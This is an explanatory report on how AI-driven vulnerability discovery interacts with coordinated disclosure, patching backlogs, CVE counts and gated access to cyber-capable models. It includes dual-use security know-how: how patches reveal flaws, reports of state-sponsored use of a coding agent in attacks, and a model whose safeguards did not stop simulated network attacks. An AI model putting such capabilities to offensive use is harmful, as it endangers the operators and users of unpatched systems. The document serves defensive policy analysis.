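# How AI providers and the organisations that run and patch software work together on cybersecurity

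## From a flaw in the code to a repaired system: who has to act

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do things the owner never allowed, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Few organisations wrote the software they run, so repairing a vulnerability takes several parties who have no authority over one another. One finds the flaw, another corrects the code, others pass the correction on, and perhaps thousands more install it.

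AI providers, the companies that develop frontier AI models and decide who may use them, now find large numbers of such flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began giving about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Restricting a powerful model to approved users is usually called gated access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first weeks, and checking, reporting and patching them became the slow part of the work.

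### One flaw, eight steps

Suppose an open-source library for decoding images, similar to many real ones, has a flaw. Web servers, phone apps and hospital record systems include the library so their developers don't have to write their own image code. A few maintainers look after the code in their spare time. When the library opens a picture, it reads the stated width and height, reserves that much memory and copies the pixels in without checking that they will fit. If a picture understates its dimensions, the library writes past the end of the reserved memory, and a skilled attacker can use that to run commands on the machine.

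Getting from this flaw to a safe system takes eight steps: discovery, triage, private report, fix, packaging, publication, installation, and a check that the fix was installed. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a long-established clearing house for vulnerability reports, lists a similar sequence of phases but stops at installation.

An AI provider can use a model to search the library for flaws without anyone's permission, because the source code is public. The model returns the suspect lines, perhaps with a picture file that crashes the program. The provider then knows about the flaw before the maintainers do. It controls the model, the computing budget and who may use the tool, but it cannot control who else is looking for flaws. Independent rediscovery, in which someone else finds the same flaw without any hint from the provider, can happen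 at any time, and that person may be a criminal.

The model's finding is only a candidate until someone triages it, which means checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious, and deciding its priority. The picture that triggers the crash is a proof of concept, a demonstration that the vulnerability exists. For findings that go through its full process, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity and looks for an existing fix. The maintainers triage the report again when it arrives, because whether the missing check matters depends partly on how they expect people to use the library. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally accepts the maintainer's rating if the two disagree.

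The AI provider reports the flaw privately to the maintainers. It decides what goes into the report and can attach a suggested patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. After that it has no control over the repair, since it cannot add the patch to the official library or make a volunteer maintainer read the report. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. The main influence a provider still has is its choice of when to publish what it knows.

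The maintainers have to write the fix or rework the suggested one. They know why the code looks as it does and which odd picture files their users depend on, and only they can change the official version. Testing takes much of the time. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) explains that a failure rate of even 1% in testing an update could affect millions of the company's customers. Anyone may copy an open-source library without telling its maintainers, so they have no list of users and cannot deliver the fix to every program that contains it.

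Many organisations get the library from a distributor, which packages other people's software and passes it on. Distributors include Linux distributions and suppliers of container images, which are ready-made bundles of a program and everything it needs to run. Distributors control the packages that their customers' machines download. They often ship an older version of the library, so they have to adapt the maintainers' change to it. Stanley, who helps publish advisories for an open-source project, wrote in June 2026 that the distributions he knew had their patched packages ready to release with the advisory.

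That requires advance warning under an embargo, a period in which those who know of the flaw agree to keep it secret. The private mailing lists described in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* allow an embargo of at most 14 days, and preferably under seven. Makers of phones and other products that contain the library also have to add the fix, and they can be slow. Willis (2025), of Google's security research team Project Zero, used the term "upstream patch gap" for the period when a fix exists at the source but companies further down have not yet added it to their products. People who run end-of-life software, which no longer receives security fixes from its makers, may get no fix from this step.

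On the agreed day, the maintainers release the corrected version with an advisory, a public notice of the problem and its remedy. The advisory normally carries a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations assign the numbers. A software maker with that authority usually numbers its own flaws, and MITRE, an American non-profit, typically does so for makers without it. The number lets a bank, its software supplier and the makers of its scanning tools be sure they mean the same flaw. Anthropic has found that some maintainers ship a fix without any advisory, in which case the bank may see only a routine update.

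Operators, the organisations that run software on live systems, are responsible for installing the patch. A hospital's staff, for example, know which machines they can restart tonight and which ones a ward depends on. Operators usually learn of the flaw when it is published, which is when attackers can learn of it too, and they rely on others to supply the patch. If they cannot install it at once, they can use a compensating control, a measure that blocks or limits the attack in the meantime. In this case, the hospital could refuse picture files from outside.

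After an update is installed, someone has to check that it took effect. A running program may keep the old library in memory until it restarts, and other products on the same machine may contain their own copies, which the update did not change. The maintainers and the AI provider cannot see either problem. Anthropic counts flaws as "patched upstream" once maintainers have released a fix, and warns that this does not guarantee wide installation. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*, described a series of credit card thefts that relied on a hole in Microsoft's web server software, for which Microsoft had released a patch a year and a half earlier.

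Fewer organisations have to act when one holds several roles. A cloud company that writes its own service and runs it on its own machines can find a flaw, fix it and install the fix without asking anyone else. In the three weeks before 22 May 2026, users of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code, which meant they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers or a disclosure process.

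### Why the finder tells the maintainers first

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw in a product told only the vendor that made it. After CERT/CC was founded in 1988, they could also report the flaw to CERT/CC, which verified the report, alerted the vendor and published the flaw once a fix was available. Schneier (2001) explained in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that this failed because vendors could avoid publication by never producing a fix. Flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to disclose them.

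Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing all the details of a flaw on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Vendors began to fix flaws faster, but attackers read the lists too. Scott Culp of Microsoft blamed published research for Code Red and Nimda, two destructive worms from 2001. Supporters of full disclosure replied that attackers had sometimes known of a flaw for months or years before its vendor did, so keeping it secret had protected nobody.

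The compromise was to keep flaws secret until a set date. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October that year it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. Schneier defended full disclosure but also wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice and then publish on the date they had set. Vendors called their preferred practice "responsible disclosure", a name that many researchers found loaded, and in 2010 Microsoft proposed "coordinated" instead. Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix a flaw and later telling the public, on an agreed schedule. Microsoft's version allowed details to be published before a patch if attacks had already begun.

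How long to keep a flaw secret is a matter of judgement. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that 45 days is already hard for a large vendor to meet and that a shorter limit would not realistically help. It also argues against waiting indefinitely, because people who see no response often feel forced to publish on their own. The wider industry settled on a longer period, usually publishing after 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Project Zero and the security firm Trail of Bits, in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, also give vendors 90 days but wait only 30 days after a patch. AI is now creating pressure to shorten these periods. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces the company's 90 days with 30 or 45, depending on severity, for reports made from 1 January 2027.

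The finder of a flaw can turn to a coordinator, such as CERT/CC, if the vendor doesn't answer or the flaw affects many products. CERT/CC first checks the report and may decline the case. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor, sets an embargo, helps develop and test the patch where necessary, and warns other companies whose products contain the code. It arranges a CVE number if nobody else will, and normally shows the vendor and the finder a draft notice a week or two before publication. If the vendor stays silent, CERT/CC tries to alert downstream companies and then publishes. CERT/CC has contacts and experience, but no more control over the code than the finder has.

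None of this binds outsiders. As CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* points out, attackers do not care when the vendor plans to release its patch, and anyone else who notices the flaw is free to publish it at any time.

### What a patch gives away

A patch is close to a description of the flaw for anyone who can read code. In the image library, the patch might add two lines that make the library stop if the pixels need more memory than it has reserved. An attacker who reads those lines can infer that every earlier version lacks the check, and knows what sort of picture to build. If the source code is secret, attackers can compare the old and new program files instead.

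Open-source projects have a particular difficulty because their code changes are often public before any package is ready. Openwall generally treats a flaw as public as soon as its fix is in a public repository. Maintainers sometimes publish the change without mentioning security, hoping nobody notices. On the oss-security mailing list, one contributor warned that some attackers could work out vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel's public mailing lists and code changes. Another contributor to the list observed that a new release containing a single unexplained fix practically shows attackers where to look.

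Unpatched systems are still at risk during the 30 or 45 days between a patch's release and the publication of the full technical details. The finder withholds the explanation and perhaps a ready-made exploit during that time, which slows down less skilled attackers. But a skilled attacker can use the patch to work out how to exploit the flaw, and Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make that much quicker and cheaper.

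### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use a flaw against a system that its operator has not yet fixed. Schneier called it the "window of exposure" and drew it as a curve of danger over time. The danger rises as word of the flaw spreads, jumps when somebody publishes an automated attack tool, and falls slowly as people install the patch. The aim is to make the area under the curve as small as possible.

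For a single system, dates are enough. Those in the table are invented, and follow the image library under the usual 90-day timetable.

| Date in 2026 (invented) | Step | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Discovery | A model flags the missing check |
| 9 March | Triage | A security firm reproduces the crash |
| 10 March | Private report | The AI provider writes to the maintainers; its 90-day deadline is 8 June |
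| 1 April | Fix and packaging | The maintainers finish the patch and warn distributors under embargo |
| 7 April | Publication | The patch, the distributors' packages and the CVE entry come out |
| 9 April | Installation | A web host updates all its servers |
| 10 April | | An attacker completes an exploit based on the patch |
| 28 April | Installation | A hospital updates the servers on its list |
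| 14 May | Check | The hospital finds a forgotten server with its own copy of the library, and repairs it |
| 22 May | | The AI provider publishes full technical details, 45 days after the patch |

If nobody else had an exploit before 10 April, the web host was never exposed. The hospital's listed servers were exposed for 18 days and the forgotten one for 34. By the time the provider published its details, the exploit had existed for six weeks.

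If a criminal group had instead found the flaw independently and had an exploit working on 20 March, the web host's window would be 20 days and the hospital's windows would be 39 and 55 days. In this second case, if the maintainers had finished the patch ten days sooner and every later event had also moved up ten days, every window would shrink by ten days. The same change would not affect the windows in the first case, because the attacker's work there began with the patch. Faster installation at the hospital would shorten its windows in both cases.

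Operators seldom know which case they are in, because attackers do not disclose what they have found. But they can measure the time from publication to a confirmed repair, which was two days for the web host, 21 days for the hospital's listed servers and 37 days for the one it forgot to list.

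## Why finding more flaws does not by itself make systems safer

When an AI model finds a flaw in a hospital's server, the server stays exposed until someone installs a fix or blocks the attack. Nobody can repair a flaw they don't know about, but if discovery speeds up and nothing else does, the main result is a longer list of known flaws that are still open. The best public record of such a list comes from Anthropic's scanning of open-source software.

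By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had counted 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The 629 known patches amount to about one for every 60 candidates. The table compares the figures for the stages in between with those Anthropic first published on 22 May.

| Stage | 22 May, high and critical only | 22 May, all severities | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
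| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

In the May figures, there were 75 patches for the 530 reports of high- and critical-severity flaws, and 97 patches for the 1,596 reports of all severities.

Candidates are very easy to produce. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis as one. Most turn out to be real flaws. Of the 1,752 that Claude had rated high or critical and people had assessed by May, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved that rating. By November, 94.2% of all reviewed findings were real, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because the faulty code is rarely reachable. Considerably fewer flaws therefore need urgent repair than there are candidates,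 though nobody knows how many fewer.

The need for human work slows every stage. By November, reviewers had examined 17% of the candidate flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human validation as the company's bottleneck even after six months of scanning. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request, so some of those are probably false alarms. Maintainers had replied to 71% of all reports, but only 12% had a known patch, so fixing the flaws is evidently a bigger problem than getting maintainers to read the reports.

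Between May and November, the share of reports with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

### Why there were so few patches

On 8 June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that something about the data looked "fishy". He also called it a big problem that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust.

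Anthropic had given three reasons for the low count in its May update. Many reports were recent, so maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period. Some projects had fixed flaws without an advisory, so Anthropic had to search for those patches itself and was probably missing some. The maintainers were also overloaded. Several said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

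The November figures allow a rough test of the first reason. For everything reported by 22 May, the 90 days had ended by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those 1,596 early reports, they would cover only 39% of them, and the real share must be lower because some of the patches were surely for later reports. (Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, so 1,596 may be somewhat too high.) More time clearly helped, but many of the early reports still had no known patch. The effect of silent fixes is harder to estimate. False alarms also explain some of the gap, since 1,129 of the early reports were sent without vetting.

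That leaves overload as a large part of the explanation. Anthropic put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw at two weeks, but such an average can only cover flaws that already have patches, so it leaves out a flaw that has sat untouched for five months.

Anthropic partly addresses Schneier's complaint about trust by publishing a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The hash is a short string of characters computed from the full description of the flaw, and changing a single word would produce a completely different string. Once the disclosure period ends, Anthropic releases the description and anyone can check that it matches the hash, so Anthropic cannot rewrite a finding unnoticed. But while the description is secret, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the finding is serious. By November, the public ledger of hashes had 7,349 entries,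 under a fifth of the candidates.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that the ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed, just 15 more than two months earlier. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, called the numbers damning. However, Anthropic's main dashboard showed 421 patches in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so its count rose by 208 over roughly the same two months. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for the German site KIberblick, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's numbers and judged the criticism partly sound and partly a misreading. Even on the higher count, seven out of eight reports have no known patch.

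### What shortens the queue

A backlog of unfixed flaws can grow even when maintainers work steadily. Suppose 30 confirmed flaws reach a project each month and its maintainers fix 10. The backlog grows by 20 a month, so after six months 120 flaws are waiting. If the maintainers fix them in the order they arrived and keep fixing 10 a month, the newest one will wait a year.

| Illustrative case | Flaws arriving per month | Flaws fixed per month | Waiting after six months | Wait for the newest |
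|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 10 | 120 | 12 months |
| Discovery doubles | 60 | 10 | 300 | 30 months |
| Arrivals fall by a third | 20 | 10 | 60 | 6 months |
| Arrivals halve | 15 | 10 | 30 | 3 months |
| Fixing doubles | 30 | 20 | 60 | 3 months |
| Fixing triples | 30 | 30 | 0 | None |

How long a flaw waits to be fixed depends on the ratio between the rates at which flaws arrive and are fixed. If *a* flaws arrive and *f* are fixed each month, with *a* larger than *f*, then after *t* months the newest flaw will wait *t* × (*a*/*f* − 1) months. With 30 arriving and 10 fixed each month, the wait after six months is 6 × (30/10 − 1), or 12 months.

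A better discovery tool with no extra help for maintainers makes the wait two and a half times as long. Doubling the rate of fixing cuts the wait to three months. Halving the number of flaws that arrive also cuts it to three months, but the maintainers fix 60 flaws in the six months instead of 120.

How flaws are reported also matters. Removing duplicates and harmless bugs before they reach the maintainers saves work. Holding back genuine flaws, as some maintainers asked Anthropic to do, eases the pressure on them but leaves a backlog with the finder. Those flaws are still in the code, and the people who could fix them don't know about them.

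Hiring more reviewers has a mixed effect for the same reason. If they only confirm flaws faster, the maintainers' backlog grows. They help more if they also identify the serious ones. If five of the 30 monthly flaws are serious and the maintainers always fix those first, every serious flaw is fixed within about a month. The maintainers can then fix only five of the other 25 each month, so after six months 120 flaws are still waiting and the newest faces a wait of two years. This queue is as long as the original one, but it is much safer because all the flaws in it are minor.

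This kind of sorting needs reliable severity ratings, but the models' ratings tend to be too high. In September, Garrity looked at findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3%.

Anthropic's real figures look worse than the invented ones. From 22 May to 2 November, the number of reports rose by about 650 a month and the number of known patches by about 100. But these reports went to 680 projects, so no single team has to handle them all. The average project has received seven or eight, though some have received many more. For example, Anthropic's published CVE records include over ten each for wolfSSL, an encryption library, and FreeRDP, a remote desktop program.

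VulnCheck warned in June that attackers could rediscover flaws during a long wait. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them.

Since October, projects that sign up for Anthropic's free scanning service have received reports as soon as a scan finishes, without waiting for human review at Anthropic. Their maintainers have to check the reports themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and says the service is for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from the service were not vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine.

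### What a CVE count measures

The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVEs) is growing faster than forecasters expected. In February FIRST, an international association of security response teams, predicted a median of 59,427 new CVEs for 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30,012 to 117,673 (SecureWorld, *FIRST Forecast*, 2026). FIRST later raised its estimate to about 66,000. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributed the growth mostly to AI tools that search for flaws on their own.

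That estimate was also far too low. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's total passed 100,000 in November. The monthly counts in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (Epoch AI, 2026) add up to 106,057 by the end of that month, against 47,801 for the whole of 2025. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) had projected 5,593 for November, assuming publishing habits would stay the same, but the actual figure was 17,223. Schneier wrote "It is a new world out there" in *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026) on 2 November. He had been very doubtful about Anthropic's data in June, but he did not doubt the overall volume.

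A CVE entry records that someone has published a flaw, so a doubling in entries does not mean that the danger has doubled. Maintainers often publish a flaw together with its fix, so a month of heavy repair work raises the count. A flaw that only a criminal group knows about is not counted. Epoch AI dates each entry by publication, so a programming mistake from fifteen years ago counts towards 2026 if someone publishes it now.

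The number of published CVEs also depends on how projects report flaws. In February 2024 the Linux project gained the authority to assign CVEs to its own flaws, and it began assigning them to thousands of bug fixes that its developers had copied into older versions. Epoch AI points out that this inflated the totals for 2024 and 2025. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other causes of growth, including numbering authorities clearing old backlogs and the increasing use of GitHub's advisories. Many open-source projects are also getting sustained attention for the first time.

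Critical-severity entries have grown faster than the total. Epoch AI's data include 11,346 of them for the first eleven months of 2026, compared with 3,986 for all of 2025. But a severity score measures what an attacker could do with a flaw, and attackers never target most flaws.

Counts of attacks come closer to measuring danger, but they show different trends. *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article on the news site The Record, reports that Google's threat researchers found 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by two thirds, not far behind the growth in published CVEs over the same months. On Google's figures, attackers used about one in 400 of the flaws published in those eight months. The Next Web, however, reported in July that roughly 200 CVEs had come under attack within 31 days of publication,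 nearly the same as the 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

Google's researchers attributed the rise in exploitation more to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks than to a large number of flaws unknown to vendors. They thought attackers might be using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of a program. If so, an organisation that takes two months to install a patch may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

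VulnCheck counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic by 9 November, of which attackers had exploited two. VulnCheck takes the low number of exploited flaws as a sign that the findings are of little use to attackers, but the number would also be low if flaws were fixed before anyone could attack them.

### When the owner can fix the code

Much of the trouble so far arises because whoever finds a flaw does not control the code. But many organisations own the software they scan, and their results are the best argument for simply giving more people better tools for finding flaws.

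Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, this was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Its team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and these repairs, like those at Mozilla and Cloudflare, did not depend on volunteers.

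The difference was that Mozilla has staff whose job is to fix Firefox and who can change its official code, not the licence, since Firefox is open source. A volunteer with the same report and suggested patch might have only an hour a week to work on them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says a person must also review and approve every patch at companies that use Claude Security, but those companies can assign someone to do it.

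Anthropic said in October that its Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own open-source scanning had found about 5,500. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the partner figure was probably an undercount, since only some partners had answered its survey. If the partners fixed their own code at roughly Mozilla's pace, the open-source backlog would be small compared with the number of flaws fixed, and the programme as a whole would be a considerable success.

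That may well be true, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm it or rule it out. The 129,000 and Cloudflare's 2,000 are both counts of flaws found. Cornelißen notes that fixes partners make quietly in their own software do not appear on Anthropic's dashboard. The Claude Security figure is a count of repairs, but it comes without the number of flaws found or their severity, so it does not give a repair rate.

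Fixing the code is enough only when its owner also runs the software. Mozilla's 271 fixes, for example, protect Firefox users once the new version is on their computers. By May, a single release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had included more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing. Customers of both companies have to install these patches.

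The table shows how many kinds of party must act after someone finds a flaw. A single kind can include many organisations, since every customer of a vendor has to install the vendor's patch.

| Kind of software | Who must act | Kinds of party |
|---|---|---|
| Run by its owner, such as a cloud company's own service | The owner writes the fix and installs it | 1 |
| Shipped by a vendor, such as a commercial database | The vendor writes the fix; each operator installs it | 2 |
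| Open source, such as an image library | The maintainers write the fix; a distributor often packages it; each operator installs it | 2 or 3 |
| Embedded in equipment, such as a library inside a hospital scanner | The library's maintainers write the fix; the equipment maker builds it into an update; the operator installs it, sometimes through a service firm | 3 or 4 |

Few programs fit into a single category. A cloud company's service probably contains dozens of open-source libraries, and when one of them has a flaw, the company has to either wait for the maintainers to fix it or patch its own copy and maintain that copy from then on.

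## Deciding which defenders get the strongest models first

Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes depended on both its own staff and early access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic decided who got the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now each run a programme that gives chosen defenders either a model the public cannot use or a public model with fewer restrictions.

### What a head start is worth

A model that helps a browser maker find flaws in its software can also help a criminal find them. If defenders get the model some months earlier, they can repair their software before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing for this reason on 7 April 2026, with a model it did not plan to release. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. Flynn (2026), at Google, called this early period an "adaptation window" in *Proactive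 cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

Estimates of how long the lead lasts vary. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a shorter lag. Two leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, Chinese developers would have matched it between early August and early November.

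In July, 100 days after the Glasswing launch, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights, which would let anyone run it without the company's oversight. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests of the model by the British and American governments. Defenders still had a lead in July, but it was much wider in writing exploits than in simulated network attacks. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack three times in ten. When tested on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never ran its own commands through any of them, while the best closed models averaged 20.

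A head start helps only against flaws that operators patch before it ends. If it lasts *h* months, and *r* months pass between finding a flaw and installing the fix, the fix arrives in time only for flaws found in the first *h* − *r* months. The cases in the table are invented and assume a head start of six months.

| Illustrative case | From finding to installation | Flaws closed in time |
|---|---|---|
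| A cloud company repairs its own service | 1 month | Those found in the first 5 months |
| A vendor repairs a product and its customers install the patch | 4 months | Those found in the first 2 months |
| An equipment maker repairs a library inside a hospital scanner | 8 months | None |

Even the hospital gains something if the equipment maker learns of the flaw on the first day, because the scanner is then open to attackers with a comparable model for two months instead of eight.

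The case for giving defenders early access fails if attackers can do damage without a comparable model, and they often can. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's commercial coding agent against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Early access to a model that is better at finding vulnerabilities does little to fix these.

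Giving some defenders early access also fails if the model or its findings leak. A member's list of unfixed flaws may be more useful to a criminal than the model, because the criminal wouldn't have to search for them. And if members mostly find flaws in code they cannot change, the months of early access run out before volunteer maintainers get to the reports.

### From a closed list to an application form

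Anthropic chose the first members of Glasswing. There were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In return, members were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Researchers outside Glasswing could use only public models.

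OpenAI offered wider access through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, which verifies who applicants are and what work they do. In April it added a top tier with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's more restrictive approach. OpenAI planned for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) said one advantage of wider access is that more kinds of organisation can report reproducible results.

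In June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company would not name them, which makes the selection hard for outsiders to judge. Organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

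A week after that expansion, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The public model, Fable 5, had new safeguards against hacking. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. From then on, the main benefit of membership was access to a model that refused fewer requests.

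In September, OpenAI also gave approved organisations first access to GPT-6 Astra, which Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* described as the company's first model with critical cybersecurity capability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would have it "in the coming days", so the approved organisations had too little time to patch much before then.

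OpenAI's programme names overlap. Daybreak is its set of cybersecurity products, and Trusted Access is the approval system for using models with fewer refusals. CyberScoop reported that Trusted Access launched two tiers in August, Blue for everyday defence and Red for more sensitive work such as penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery* covered the Cyber Partner Program in June. It lets security vendors build the models into their own products. OpenAI now calls its partner programme the Daybreak Defense Network. Patch the Planet sends researchers to help open-source maintainers.

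Google started later, with a July pilot that offered a cybersecurity model only to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published prices or selection criteria. On 2 September the company launched the Fairwind Program, with a newer model and more than 650 partners.

Since August, Anthropic has let customers on its Enterprise plans use Mythos 5 to scan their own code and suggest patches, without giving them direct access to the model. They cannot use the scanner to ask for an exploit. In October, Anthropic began accepting direct applications for access to Mythos models through an expanded Cyber Verification Program, and said that Glasswing members would move into the top tier. The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's guide to Daybreak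 and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published size | About 200 organisations in Glasswing (June) | 2,000 organisations and workspaces (September) | Over 650 partners (September) |
| Who qualifies | Defense tier: organisations and individuals. Red Team and Specialized tiers: organisations only | Blue: organisations and individuals. Red: organisations only | Organisations, with priority for governments, critical infrastructure and core technology platforms |
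| Vetting | Identity or business check; proof of testing work for Red Team; joint review with the US government for Specialized | Identity check and review of the intended work; stronger verification for Red | Background check on security history and ethical record |
| What they receive | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer on the newest ones too, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, a tool that writes and tests fixes |
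| What they owe | Authorised work only; security controls; usually, letting Anthropic retain their data | Authorised internal work only; a physical security key for individuals | Internal security teams only; records of employees' use; no resale |
| Who pays | The user, through a paid plan | The user, with subsidies for some small operators and half-price Blue for governments | Apparently the user, as a Google Cloud customer |

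Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and on Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for the Specialized tier, which allows at most 25 users per organisation. That tier is for teams with permission to attack critical systems such as power grids, and running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. A maker of hospital software that applies today would therefore normally get Defense access, while a similar firm that joined Glasswing in June moves to the top tier.

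None of the published conditions requires members to fix the flaws they find or to report how much they have fixed. This is the biggest gap in all three programmes, because the head start helps only to the extent that members fix flaws.

### The US government's part

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for early government access to powerful AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* adds that a classified test of cyber abilities determines which models the framework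 covers, and quotes the order's statement that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The lead over other developers is four to seven months, so defenders lose between a seventh and a quarter of their head start if a developer waits even 30 days for the government to finish before admitting anyone else.

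On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a mandatory export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not quickly separate foreign from American users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

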